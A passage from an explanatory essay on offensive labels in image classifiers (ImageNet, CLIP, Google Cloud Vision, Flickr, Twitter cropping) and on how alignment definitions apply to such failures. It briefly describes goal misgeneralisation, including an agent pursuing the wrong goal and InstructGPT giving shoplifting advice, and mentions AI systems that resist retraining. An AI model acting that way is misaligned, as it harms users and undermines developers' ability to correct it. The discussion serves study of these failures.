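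For each word, the builders collected pictures from image search engines and paid online workers to pick the ones that fitted. In 2009 they dropped the words that WordNet described as offensive or derogatory, but many insults remained. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane under "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) suggest that workers approved such pictures partly because people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows something.

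In 2019 Crawford, a researcher, and Paglen, an artist, drew public attention to the list by training a classifier on the person categories alone. They put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photo and get a label for each face. It labelled Barber (2019), writing in Wired, "a person of no influence". It labelled other users debtors or rape suspects, and applied outdated racial terms to some. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation. It showed what a classifier trained on these labels does, but not that commercial products used them, and Barber pointed out that developers rarely used most of the labels for people.

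Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's original builders, were meanwhile reviewing the list. They asked 12 graduate students to flag every category that was offensive, such as a slur, or sensitive, meaning that it might offend if applied inappropriately. The students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories. These contained 600,040 images, about half of the images of people, and Yang and colleagues planned to remove them all. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted how much "technical de-biasing" could achieve.

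### Vegetarians and great-nieces

Many of the 1,239 remaining categories, though not insults, were things a photo can't show, such as "vegetarian", "policyholder" and "great-niece". Yang and colleagues had online workers rate how easily each category brought a picture to mind, from 1 to 5. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, and Yang and colleagues recommended that nobody train a classifier on the other 1,081. The 158 categories would leave 133,697 images, about 11 percent of the original images of people.

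The rating is a rough guide. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, perhaps because people pictured their own daughters, but a photo can't show that a woman is somebody's daughter.

Yang and colleagues then trained a standard network to sort photos into 143 of the inoffensive categories. It was right 63.8 percent of the time on the categories that people found easy to picture, and 53 percent on the others. Random guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time. Some of the hard-to-picture categories have visual clues, but the network also scored 89 percent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Most of the pictures in that category showed old artefacts, and some had no people in them.

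A classifier can score well on a label that makes no sense for a photo. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume. A network can learn the costume and pass any test that uses pictures from the same source, but its low error rate would then measure how well it had learned a stereotype.

### Adding the word "child"

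A developer can change CLIP's label set and keep everything else the same. The developer types a list of labels, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the photo, without further training. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used this in an experiment reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Agarwal and colleagues also discuss the experiment.

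Researchers gave CLIP 10,000 portraits to label from FairFace, a collection designed to balance race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women in each of seven racial groups. The researchers added four animal labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

| FairFace group | Given an animal label | Given a crime label |
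|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave 4.9 percent of the portraits an animal label. It gave crime labels to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women. People under 20 fared worst, with about 18 percent getting a crime label and 14 percent an animal label.

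The researchers then added a "child" label and ran the test again. The share of three- to nine-year-olds given an animal or crime label fell from 35 to 4.3 percent, and the share of 10- to 19-year-olds fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent. The share changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any group aged 20 or over.

The model and its training data were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the drop. The first list probably had no good label for a six-year-old, since "man" and "woman" describe adults, and CLIP had to pick one of the labels listed.

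The missing label doesn't explain all of the harmful labels. Among people in their thirties, 13.9 percent got an insulting label before the change and 13.4 percent after it, although the list already had ordinary labels for adults. The list also had labels for both Black and white people, but CLIP gave animal labels to Black people 2.6 times as often as to white people. That gap most likely comes from what CLIP learned in training.

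The high rate of crime labels for white people is harder to explain, given how often web captions link Black people with crime. Perhaps captions seldom mention that somebody is white, so "white man" is a weak match for most photos of white men and "criminal" can more easily outscore it. This is a guess, but a rerun with plain "man" and "woman" on the list of labels would test it.

CLIP classified faces well by the usual measure, accuracy. It identified gender with more than 95 percent accuracy in every racial group and made no mistakes on the members of Congress. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is wrong, and could be dangerous, to call a model "better" because it is more accurate.

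The labels also depended on the minimum probability required to show them. When CLIP labeled photos of the members of Congress from a list of 300 occupations, the top labels at a threshold of 4 percent included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Newer models have solved only part of the problem. *DataComp* repeated the test on FairFace and a second collection of faces, with the animal and crime labels on separate lists. Its models almost never chose an animal label, but one of the best still gave a crime label to a significant share of people. Another model, trained with extra data from outside the project, was often worse.

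*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) describes a small test in which researchers gave CLIP a photo of a man and a woman and four labels: male, female, missing person and suspected murderer. When they drew a circle around one of the people, CLIP became more likely to choose one of the last two labels. The researchers suspect that the training pictures included police footage and missing-person reports with people marked in this way. If so, the data explain why CLIP connects circles with murder, but CLIP could call someone a suspected murderer only because the researchers had included that label.

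### Google drops "man" and "woman"

In February 2020 Google removed two much more ordinary labels, "man" and "woman", from Cloud Vision. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) reports that the company emailed developers to say the tool would label people "person" instead. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Google's reason, that a person's gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". The Jakarta Post's *Google AI tool to no longer label people in photos* (2020) reports that the AI bias expert Frederike Kaltheuner welcomed the change because the two labels assume that gender is binary.

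Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had responded to the *Gender Shades* audit by reducing errors while keeping the same two labels. Google's reason would apply even to a classifier with no measurable errors. Its labels would only match those that people had given the test photos, often by appearance. Katzman and colleagues treat apparently perfect gender labelling as a sign that a system reifies gender, because they think perfect labelling is impossible.

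The label also denies people the chance to define themselves. Katzman and colleagues add that any label for a social group can make its members more visible, and so more exposed to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job. A correct guess about someone's religion or sexual orientation could do more damage in this way than a wrong one.

In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues ran 597 studio portraits through five image-tagging services in August 2021, repeating a test they had first done in 2018. Google's service no longer used gender labels, age labels or the label "beauty". But it didn't label any of the portraits "person", although Google had promised to use that label and had used it in 2018. Its new labels included "human body" and "mammal". "Mammal" is correct for everyone in the portraits, but it is a strange thing to call a person, and a risky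 label for Google, which has already had to apologise for the label "gorillas".

The other four services kept their gender labels, with poor results. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of women whom Amazon's service labelled as women fell from 87 to 43 percent, while the share of men it labelled as men rose from 23 to 82 percent. Microsoft's tagger, a different product from the one in *Gender Shades*, labelled only 6 percent of the women as women. These errors were a practical reason to drop the labels, separate from Google's principle.

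### What removal takes away

Removing a label can do harm too. Katzman and colleagues point out that the obvious way to avoid reifying a group is to remove its label, but the obvious way to avoid erasing the group is to keep the label and apply it to the right photos. A developer can't do both. For example, a description of a wedding album that calls every guest "person" misgenders nobody, but it isn't much use to a blind user who asked for it.

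The review of ImageNet classed "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as unsafe categories, although neither is an insult. Removing "Zen Buddhist" stops a classifier from guessing from a photo that a stranger is a Zen Buddhist, but it also stops the classifier from using the label when the person's religion is the point of the picture.

Other repairs have similar side effects. A developer could avoid stereotypes by giving Black and white football players the same mix of labels, but Katzman and colleagues note that this can hide how race has shaped the players' lives. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

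Crawford and Paglen raise a different objection to taking whole datasets offline. ImageNet's pictures of people began to disappear from its website in January 2019, but many developers already had copies. The removal made it harder for outsiders to trace a product's insulting labels back to the pictures it was trained on.

Adding a label sometimes avoids the problem. Adding "child" protected children from insults without erasing anyone. But adding "non-binary" to a gender classifier would only partly help, because the classifier would still be guessing people's gender from their appearance.

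### A fault in the data or in the task?

A bad label set can be seen as a data failure. ImageNet's labels and pictures come in the same dataset, and Yang and colleagues repaired it by deleting parts of it. This view works well when a reasonable label has the wrong pictures. For example, ImageNet's "mother" category contains mostly women holding children, and better pictures would improve it. The view works badly for "loser", because no annotator, however careful, could find the right photos for that category.

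On the other reading, the label set is part of the task developers give the classifier, so a bad label set is an alignment failure in the broad sense. Expected-cost calculations support this reading. The worked example about gorillas assumed that a correct label costs nothing, but a cost matrix has entries for correct labels too. Suppose that showing "loser" costs 10 when annotators would agree with it and 1,000 when they wouldn't, and that showing no label costs 0.1. The expected cost of showing "loser" is then at least 10 however confident the model is, so the classifier should never show it.

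Cross-entropy doesn't account for the harm a correctly applied label can do, because it only measures how well the model's predictions match the annotators' labels. If annotators label a child in sunglasses "loser", then the better the model learns, the more confidently it will apply that label to other children in sunglasses. The assumptions that every mistake is equally bad and that every correct label is harmless are both questionable.

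The CLIP experiment also favours this reading, at least for the children. Nobody annotated any photos between the two runs, and the researchers wrote the list of labels after training. The difference in how often Black and white people were given animal labels is better evidence for the data account, because the list had suitable labels for both groups from the start.

Alignment failure means a mismatch with what the responsible people want, and that doesn't describe every bad label set. It describes ImageNet, whose builders tried to keep slurs out and failed. It doesn't describe ImageNet Roulette, which insulted people because Crawford and Paglen wanted the public to see the insults, or Wu and Zhang's "criminality" classifier, which labeled faces as criminal because they wanted a program that did so. Their mistake was wanting such a program, so neither more photos of convicts nor a different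 loss function would have made it acceptable.

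## Does a classifier that mislabels people count as misaligned, and how could one tell?

Wu and Zhang deliberately built a program that labels faces as criminal. Whether to call it misaligned depends on the definition, and AI researchers use several. Some would call any classifier that insults people misaligned, while others doubt that the word applies to classifiers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that the phrase "value alignment" still lacks an agreed meaning.

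To compare the definitions, suppose a photo app labels a picture of a Black woman at a concert "gorilla". The app always shows its most probable label, as if all mistakes were equally bad. In one version, the picture is so blurred that only 20 percent of pictures like it show people, and the model correctly gives "person" a probability of 0.20 and "gorilla" 0.80. The probabilities are right, so the fault is in the rule for choosing a label. In the other version, the picture clearly shows a woman, but the model gives "person" a probability of only 0.00001, so the probabilities themselves are wrong.

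### Honest mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. He calls this *intent alignment* and has used "alignment" in this sense since 2017. People judge human assistants similarly. An assistant who misunderstands an instruction can still be trying to help, and knowing more would make them more useful but no more aligned.

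An assistant who took the woman in the clear photo for a gorilla would have made an honest mistake. The blurred photo is harder to judge. An assistant who saw a one-in-five chance that it showed a person, knew the history of the insult and wrote "gorilla" anyway would not be trying to do what the company wants. An assistant who had never heard of the insult might still be trying to do so. The classifier is more like the ignorant assistant, because its training labels contain no information about which mistakes are insulting.

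So neither version of the case is misalignment by Christiano's definition. The definition may not apply, since Christiano accepts that it can be meaningless to ask whether a very limited system is aligned.

### The wrong objective or poor learning

Other definitions concern the objective that people gave the system. Russell warns against machines that pursue fixed objectives that may diverge from our own. On this view, treating all mistakes as equally bad is a misaligned objective in both versions, because neither the company nor its users see mistakes that way. But that objective explains only the label on the blurred photo, because even weighting mistakes as in the worked example would not change the label on the clear one.

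*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two by where the process went wrong. An objective is wrong if pursuing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In that limit, the app would still label the blurred photo a gorilla, because 80 percent of pictures like it show gorillas, but it would label the clear photo correctly. The paper puts errors like the one on the clear photo in a separate category, for systems with the right objective but too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model.

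"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has another category for cases where designers can judge any single case but can't feasibly do so often. Anyone at Google could have seen that the label on Alciné's photos was an insult, but nobody could check every photo in the app. This category also includes insults that nobody has thought to list.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a DeepMind paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), draws a similar distinction, between *specification* and *robustness* problems. It introduces small simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and each world has a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. The problem is one of specification if the agent's reward differs from the hidden score, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still does badly, for example because conditions have changed.

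In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third heading, *assurance*. *Safe Machine Learning*, a page from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes it as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. Under these headings, the blurred photo is a specification problem, and the clear photo is a robustness problem, at least if the training photos included few evening concerts. Releasing the app without noticing the label is an assurance failure in both versions.

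### What training produced

Developers choose an objective, but training doesn't always produce a system that follows it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates *outer alignment*, which means matching the loss function to what the programmers intend, from *inner alignment*, which means matching the trained model's own objective to the loss function.

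The distinction between inner and outer misalignment fits a photo classifier badly. The inner problem arises only when a trained model itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective, and Hubinger and colleagues write that image classifiers generally don't. The outer problem concerns the loss function, but the assumption that all errors are equally bad lies in the rule for choosing a label, not in cross-entropy. Under a strict reading of the definition, the loss is not at fault in either version. If the rule for choosing a label counts as part of the objective, the blurred photo is a case of outer misalignment.

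Autor and colleagues adapted the idea to classifiers and included the decision rule. They call a system *externally aligned* if its loss function and decision rule together produce the system that best serves the developer's aims. It is *internally aligned* if training produces the best model by its own loss. The app with the blurred photo is internally aligned but not externally. With the clear photo it is neither, because a better model would have had a lower loss. External alignment also rules out ordinary incompetence. A model that misses pneumonia because it was trained on too few X-rays is not externally aligned, even if its developers weighted every kind of error correctly.

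Alignment can also fail when the objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it could follow a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a bot that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but its behaviour fitted the goal of following the bot.

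Shah and colleagues also apply this to image classifiers. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. The classifier then labeled any animal in the snow a wolf, as if its goal were to detect snow. Wu and Zhang's classifier may have had a similar fault. Critics suggested that the non-criminals in its photos were smiling and the criminals were frowning. If so, it had learned to detect smiles.

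A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting and its actual behaviour fits some other task. Capable here means that a little extra training would get the model to do the intended task well. With the clear photo, the other task might be finding dark shapes in dim light, but one photo can't establish that. A developer would have to check whether the label follows darkness across many pictures, and whether a few hundred evening photos are enough to correct the mistake. If correcting it takes a huge new collection, the model lacked the ability, and Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

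| Definition | Blurred photo | Clear photo |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: the system tries to do what people want | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Russell: the objective matches ours | Misaligned, which explains the label | Misaligned, which doesn't explain the label |
| Amodei and colleagues: the objective is safe given perfect learning | Wrong objective | Poor data or too simple a model |
| Hubinger and colleagues: inner and outer alignment | Outer misalignment, if the decision rule counts | Neither explains the label |
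| Shah and colleagues: goal misgeneralisation | No, since the model learned correctly | Possibly, depending on further tests |
| Autor and colleagues: external and internal alignment | External misalignment only | Both kinds of misalignment |

Goal misgeneralisation also shows that a failure can be both an alignment failure and a data failure, because the usual remedy is more varied data. Shah and colleagues tested this remedy on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained on such levels ran to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The original failure was an alignment failure by their definition, but it was also a data failure because more varied training data fixed it.

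### Does a classifier have a goal at all?

Some of these definitions assume that the system has a goal, which seems strange to say of a program that sorts photos. Hubinger and colleagues compare such systems to a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible caps, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. One could say its objective is to behave exactly like a bottle cap, but this would tell us nothing new.

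Others use the word more freely. Russell notes that AI researchers' concept of an agent, something that perceives and acts, covers even thermostats. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had goals and intentions. The paper leaves open whether it does. Shah and colleagues similarly require no inner representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

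The best reason to talk about a classifier's goal is that it can help predict mistakes. For example, if we know that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow, we can correctly predict that it will label a husky on a ski slope "wolf". But the classifier won't try to get more snow into the picture, as an agent that wanted snow might, and it won't resist a developer who retrains it. The worry about AI systems that work against people to reach their goals therefore doesn't apply to it.

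The objective account also doesn't require the classifier to want anything. The mismatch can be between the app people wanted, which never insults anyone, and the one they built, which treats an insulting label like any other mistake.

### One word for two problems

The writer Brian Christian argues for using "alignment" broadly. In *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says he began his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) with a hunch that fairness research and AI safety research were the same project. In both, researchers try to get machine-learning systems to do what we want, whether the system is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he talked to disagreed. Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, told him that the two sets of problems were closely related even at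 a technical level.

Gabriel and Ghazavi use the term *social value misalignment* for systems that violate fairness or otherwise fail to do what society wants. Their examples include face-analysis software that worked poorly for women and people who weren't white, so the term covers the mislabeling of the clear photo even if a shortage of data caused it. They also point out that most alignment researchers imagine one person giving instructions to one machine. The woman at the concert may never have used the photo app, and a definition based only on what its operator wants leaves her out.

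A further, practical reason for the wide use is that some methods serve both fields. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists learning under distribution shift among the main challenges of alignment. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, and argues that researchers on each side can adapt the other's methods. Shah and colleagues suggest one method that might transfer, which is to keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a person when the models disagree. This might flag the clear photo, provided at least one model recognised the woman.

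The main objection to using "misaligned" this widely is that it blurs the difference between incompetence and wrong aims, which can need opposite treatment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using two learned models. One predicts the results of each action, and the other scores those results. Better predictions will help if the agent fails because it predicts badly, but they can make things worse if the scores are wrong, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

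Classifiers have a version of this problem. A more accurate model would label the clear photo correctly, but a "criminality" classifier that better matched police and court records would only reproduce the prejudices of police and courts more faithfully.

The wide use of "misalignment" can also make it a synonym for "mistake". If every unwanted output counts as misalignment, then so does the app labeling a husky as a malamute.

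It isn't obvious whether companies are held more accountable when a harm is called an alignment failure or a data failure. Blaming the objective draws attention to the people who chose it, whereas blaming the data can make the harm sound like an accident of data collection. However, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that alignment's technical focus and its talk of dangerous machines that people must control help developers evade accountability. Calling an app misaligned can also make it sound as though the app were to blame.

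The wide use of "alignment" works well enough as the name of a field, but it doesn't tell a developer what caused a failure or which repair would work. One online review of Christian's book says that Google's classifier labelled Black people as gorillas because its training data contained so few of them, and that the good solution is to add more. Someone can accept that explanation and still call the case an alignment problem, as Gabriel and Ghazavi would.

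### Making one repair at a time

It is more useful to replace one part of the system at a time and see whether the harm goes away. This test is a proposal, not an established method. It extends the distinction that Amodei and colleagues draw between a wrong objective and poor learning.

The first test keeps the rule that treats all mistakes as equally bad, but replaces the model's probabilities with the true ones. If the harmful labels disappear, better learning would have been enough to prevent them. The second test keeps the model's probabilities, but chooses labels using the right penalty for each kind of mistake. If the harmful labels disappear, better penalties would have been enough. The third test makes both changes.

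Suppose a developer runs the test on a large photo library. All the numbers are invented.

| Version of the system | People labelled "gorilla" |
|---|---|
| As built | 500 |
| True probabilities, equal costs | 20 |
| Model's probabilities, right costs | 60 |
| True probabilities, right costs | 1 |

Using the true probabilities removes 480 of the 500 labels, and using the right costs removes 440. These add up to 920, more than the total, because either change alone would have corrected most of the photos. The next table shows one way the photos could divide up, using the costs from the worked example. Those costs allow the "gorilla" label only if the probability of a person is below one in 10,000.

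| Photos | Model's probability of a person | True probability of a person | What removes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 0.20 | 0.99 | Either change |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | Only true probabilities |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Only the right costs |
| 9 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | Only both changes together |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Neither |

The clear version of the concert photo is among the 50 that only true probabilities can correct, and the blurred version is among the 10 that only the right costs can correct. The developer has accepted the risk of the one insult remaining in the last row, because nearly every photo that looks like the mislabeled one shows a gorilla.

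### Why the blame has no fixed shares

Percentages calculated from these counts, such as the share of the harm due to poor learning and the share due to the objective, depend on which repair the developer makes first.

| Order of repair | Labels removed by true probabilities | Labels removed by the right costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities first | 480 | 19 |
| Costs first | 59 | 440 |

Better probabilities get credit for 96 percent of the original 500 labels in the first order and 12 percent in the second, although the photos, the model and the harm are the same. A burglary through two unlocked doors, one behind the other, raises the same difficulty, because locking either door would have prevented it.

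Averaging the two orders attributes about 270 labels to the probabilities and 230 to the costs. Economists call this average a *Shapley value* and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. It is a reasonable convention for splitting credit, but it doesn't reveal a true share. The table of photos is more informative than any percentage because it shows how many insults each repair would prevent on its own and how many only both together would prevent.

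Either repair would remove the insult from the 430 photos in the first row, but the two are not equally good. True probabilities lead the app to show "person", whereas the right costs lead it to show nothing, as in the worked example, which makes those people's photos harder to find.

If a test counts only insults, hiding the label altogether will also score well, because it brings the count to zero. The developer should count the harm from lost labels too. If the stricter rule also removed the label from 30,000 photos of real gorillas, at 0.1 each, the total would be 3,000, the same as three insults.

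### What counts as a true probability?

For this test, the "true probability" that a photo shows a person should be the share of similar-looking photos that show people. If it were based on knowing what each photo shows, every probability would be 0 or 1. The app would then make no mistakes whatever its costs, so the test would always attribute the original mistakes to the learning.

That share depends on how finely the developer groups the photos. Suppose 990 of 1,000 evening photos show people and all 9,000 daytime photos show gorillas. If the developer groups all the photos together, people make up 9.9 percent of them, so the equal-cost rule labels every photo "gorilla" and the costs seem to be at fault. If the developer groups the evening photos separately, the same rule labels them "person" and the learning seems to be at fault.

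A sensible standard is what careful human viewers can tell from the picture alone. If ten viewers all see a woman in a photo, the true probability that it shows a person is close to 1. If they disagree, the photo is ambiguous, and the developer needs to find out how often photos like it show people.

Wrong probabilities don't always come from the data. Amodei and colleagues put poor data and an insufficiently expressive model in the same category, and stopping training too early can have a similar effect. To find out whether the photos are responsible, the developer would have to retrain the same network in the same way on better photos. If a bigger network or longer training gives good results with the old photos, a shortage of data wasn't the only problem.

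Neither change alters the label set, which can also be at fault. A developer could improve the label set as a third change and run the test on every combination. Three changes can be made in six orders, so percentages of blame would mean even less.

Changing the penalties for errors is the easier part of the test, because a developer who has kept the model's scores can reassign all the labels without retraining. Repeating this with the penalty for an insulting label set at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 also shows how much the result depends on the exact figure.

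Outsiders can try this test on CLIP because OpenAI released the model. The FairFace portraits show recognisable faces, so replacing CLIP's probabilities with the true ones would remove practically all of the animal labels it gave them. The number of these labels that the right misclassification costs would remove depends on how much probability CLIP gave to the labels for people, which anyone with the portraits can compute.

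### Applying the test to Google Photos

Half of the test is fairly easy to apply to Google Photos. People who saw Alciné's screenshot could tell that it showed two people, so the true probability of a person was close to 1. Even a rule that treats all mistakes as equally bad would then have selected "person" over "gorilla". That rule alone therefore can't explain the label, and the classifier must also have been wrong about what was in the picture.

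This limits what Russell's argument can establish about the case. He may well be right that Google treated every mistake as equally bad, but that could have been only one of two faults behind the error. The former employees' explanation isn't proven either. Having too few photos of Black people would likely lead to a wrong probability, but poor exposure or a weak network could have produced it too.

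The other half of the test requires the scores the classifier gave the concert photos. If penalties like those in the worked example would have stopped the insulting label from appearing, Google missed two separate chances to prevent it.

Scores for those 80 photos wouldn't be enough, because pictures from one concert probably all belong in the same row of the table. Google would need mislabelled photos from many users, with a range of skin tones and lighting, and human judgements of what each one shows. It would also have to disclose the rule that turned scores into labels in 2015. Finally, it would need to retrain the old network on a better collection to tell whether the bad probabilities came from a shortage of photos or from something else.

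Shah and colleagues found a similar gap with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suspected goal misgeneralisation, in which the model might have learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left open whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

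## What did other companies do, and what do their remedies show?

Google has never released the scores that would show why its app mislabelled Alciné's photos, and other companies rarely release theirs. After most incidents, outsiders know only what the company said and what it changed. Five cases from 2015 to 2022 suggest that the change is usually weak evidence of the cause. A company that raises a threshold may not have weighed the possible errors wrongly, and one that collects new photos may not have had poor data.

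### "Ape" disappears from Flickr

Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, began tagging users' photos automatically in early May 2015, about seven weeks before Alciné found his folder labeled "gorillas". CNN (2015) reports that the software tagged a photo of a Black man named William "ape" and "animal", and gave the same tags to a photo of a white woman wearing face paint. It also tagged photos of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym".

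A Flickr spokesman said the company knew about the inaccurate tags and was working on a fix, but he named no cause. Within about two weeks of the launch, Flickr had corrected the tags on both people. Imaging Resource's *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’* (2015) reports that the software no longer seemed to use the tag "ape", and Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that Flickr removed some tags altogether. So Flickr was blocking labels a month before Google did. The tags on the concentration camp photos took longer to fix. Imaging Resource found on 20 May that "sport" no longer appeared on them, but CNN wrote a day later that the errors remained.

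CNN concluded from the photo of the woman in face paint that the software didn't take skin colour into account. Two photos are too few to support that conclusion. The face paint alone could have produced the tag, and the software could still have made the mistake far more often with Black people who weren't wearing any.

Flickr also said its software would learn from the tags users deleted. This is a data remedy, since each deletion is a new training example, but a deletion records only that a tag was wrong. Unless Flickr gave some deletions extra weight, removing "ape" from a portrait would change the model no more than removing "skyline" from a picture of a bridge. Someone also has to see the insult before deleting it, and that is often the person in the photo.

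### A thermometer in a dark hand

On 3 April 2020, Google's Cloud Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer a "gun". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch then put a light overlay on the hand, and the label changed to "tool" (Kayser-Bril, *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*). Google changed the system within days.

Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, quotes Tracy Frey, a director at Google, who called the result unacceptable and said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", with no evidence of systemic bias. Google gave no error rates, so its finding does not rule out a large difference between skin tones. The service could have mislabelled thermometers in light hands too, but much less often.

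Frey said that Google had "adjusted the confidence scores". This could mean that Google corrected the scores themselves, a form of calibration, or that it kept them and required a higher score before showing "gun". AlgorithmWatch later described the second change, reporting that the service now shows the label only when its confidence is high.

A threshold can't be the whole cause, though. Cloud Vision presumably applied the same threshold to both versions of the picture, so the label changed because the model scored them differently. The model must have learned to respond to skin tone, or to something else the overlay changed, such as contrast. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology, told Kayser-Bril that such false associations most likely come from the training data. Companies often pay annotators a few cents per task, which encourages them to work fast and give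 the answers their clients expect.

Raising the threshold can reduce the harm without closing the gap between groups. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of every 1,000 thermometers in dark-skinned hands as guns, and 20 of every 1,000 in light-skinned hands. A higher threshold might cut these figures to 6 and 1. The classifier would then make far fewer mistakes, but they would be six times as common for dark-skinned hands, up from three times.

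The higher threshold also makes the classifier miss some real guns. Missing a gun matters little in a photo search but a lot in a weapons detector, where false alarms are dangerous too. In October 2025, police handcuffed a student at a Maryland school after a detector mistook a bag of chips for a firearm, according to OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025).

Changing the threshold for "gun" does not fix other labels. AlgorithmWatch later found that Cloud Vision labelled a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammals" but did not apply that label to a version with lighter skin. This time Frey pointed to the data, saying that models learn from the real world and may amplify its biases. AlgorithmWatch lists three possible causes: too few Black people in the training photos, racist tagging by annotators, and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness.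 It thinks nobody can tell which of these is the cause without an independent audit.

### Twitter gives up cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photos for its timeline. Twitter trained the model on records of where people look in pictures and centred each crop on the point the model scored highest. The model isn't strictly a classifier, because it scores points in a picture instead of labels, but in both cases a rule picks the highest score.

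In September 2020, Twitter users posted pictures of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, and the previews showed only the lighter-skinned one. Twitter responded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested for bias before release and found none. For each comparison, such as white and Black faces, it had joined 200 pairs of faces and recorded which face in each pair contained the top-scoring point.

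In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test for Twitter with 10,000 pairs of celebrity photos per comparison. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from an even split.

| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% |
| White people over Black people | 54% |
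| White women over Black women | 57% |
| White men over Black men | 52% |

The widest gap was between white women and Black men, with the model choosing the women 63.5 percent of the time.

The first test was probably too small to find the racial gap. With 200 pairs, chance can move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the test would detect a true rate of 54 percent only about one time in five. With 10,000 pairs, that margin shrinks to 1 point.

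Yee and colleagues identified one cause, *argmax bias*, in the decision rule. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, a rule that always picks the highest score shows the first face every time. Everyone who posts that photo gets the same crop, and if a popular account posts it, millions of people may see only one of the two faces. Always picking the highest score also turns a slight lean in a classifier's probabilities into uniform labels.

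The rule can only amplify an existing difference in scores, and contrast may explain part of that difference. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining them in pairs, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. An outsider's informal test on a plain white background had also favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues consider contrast a plausible but unproven explanation, and they didn't examine whether the eye-tracking data contributed.

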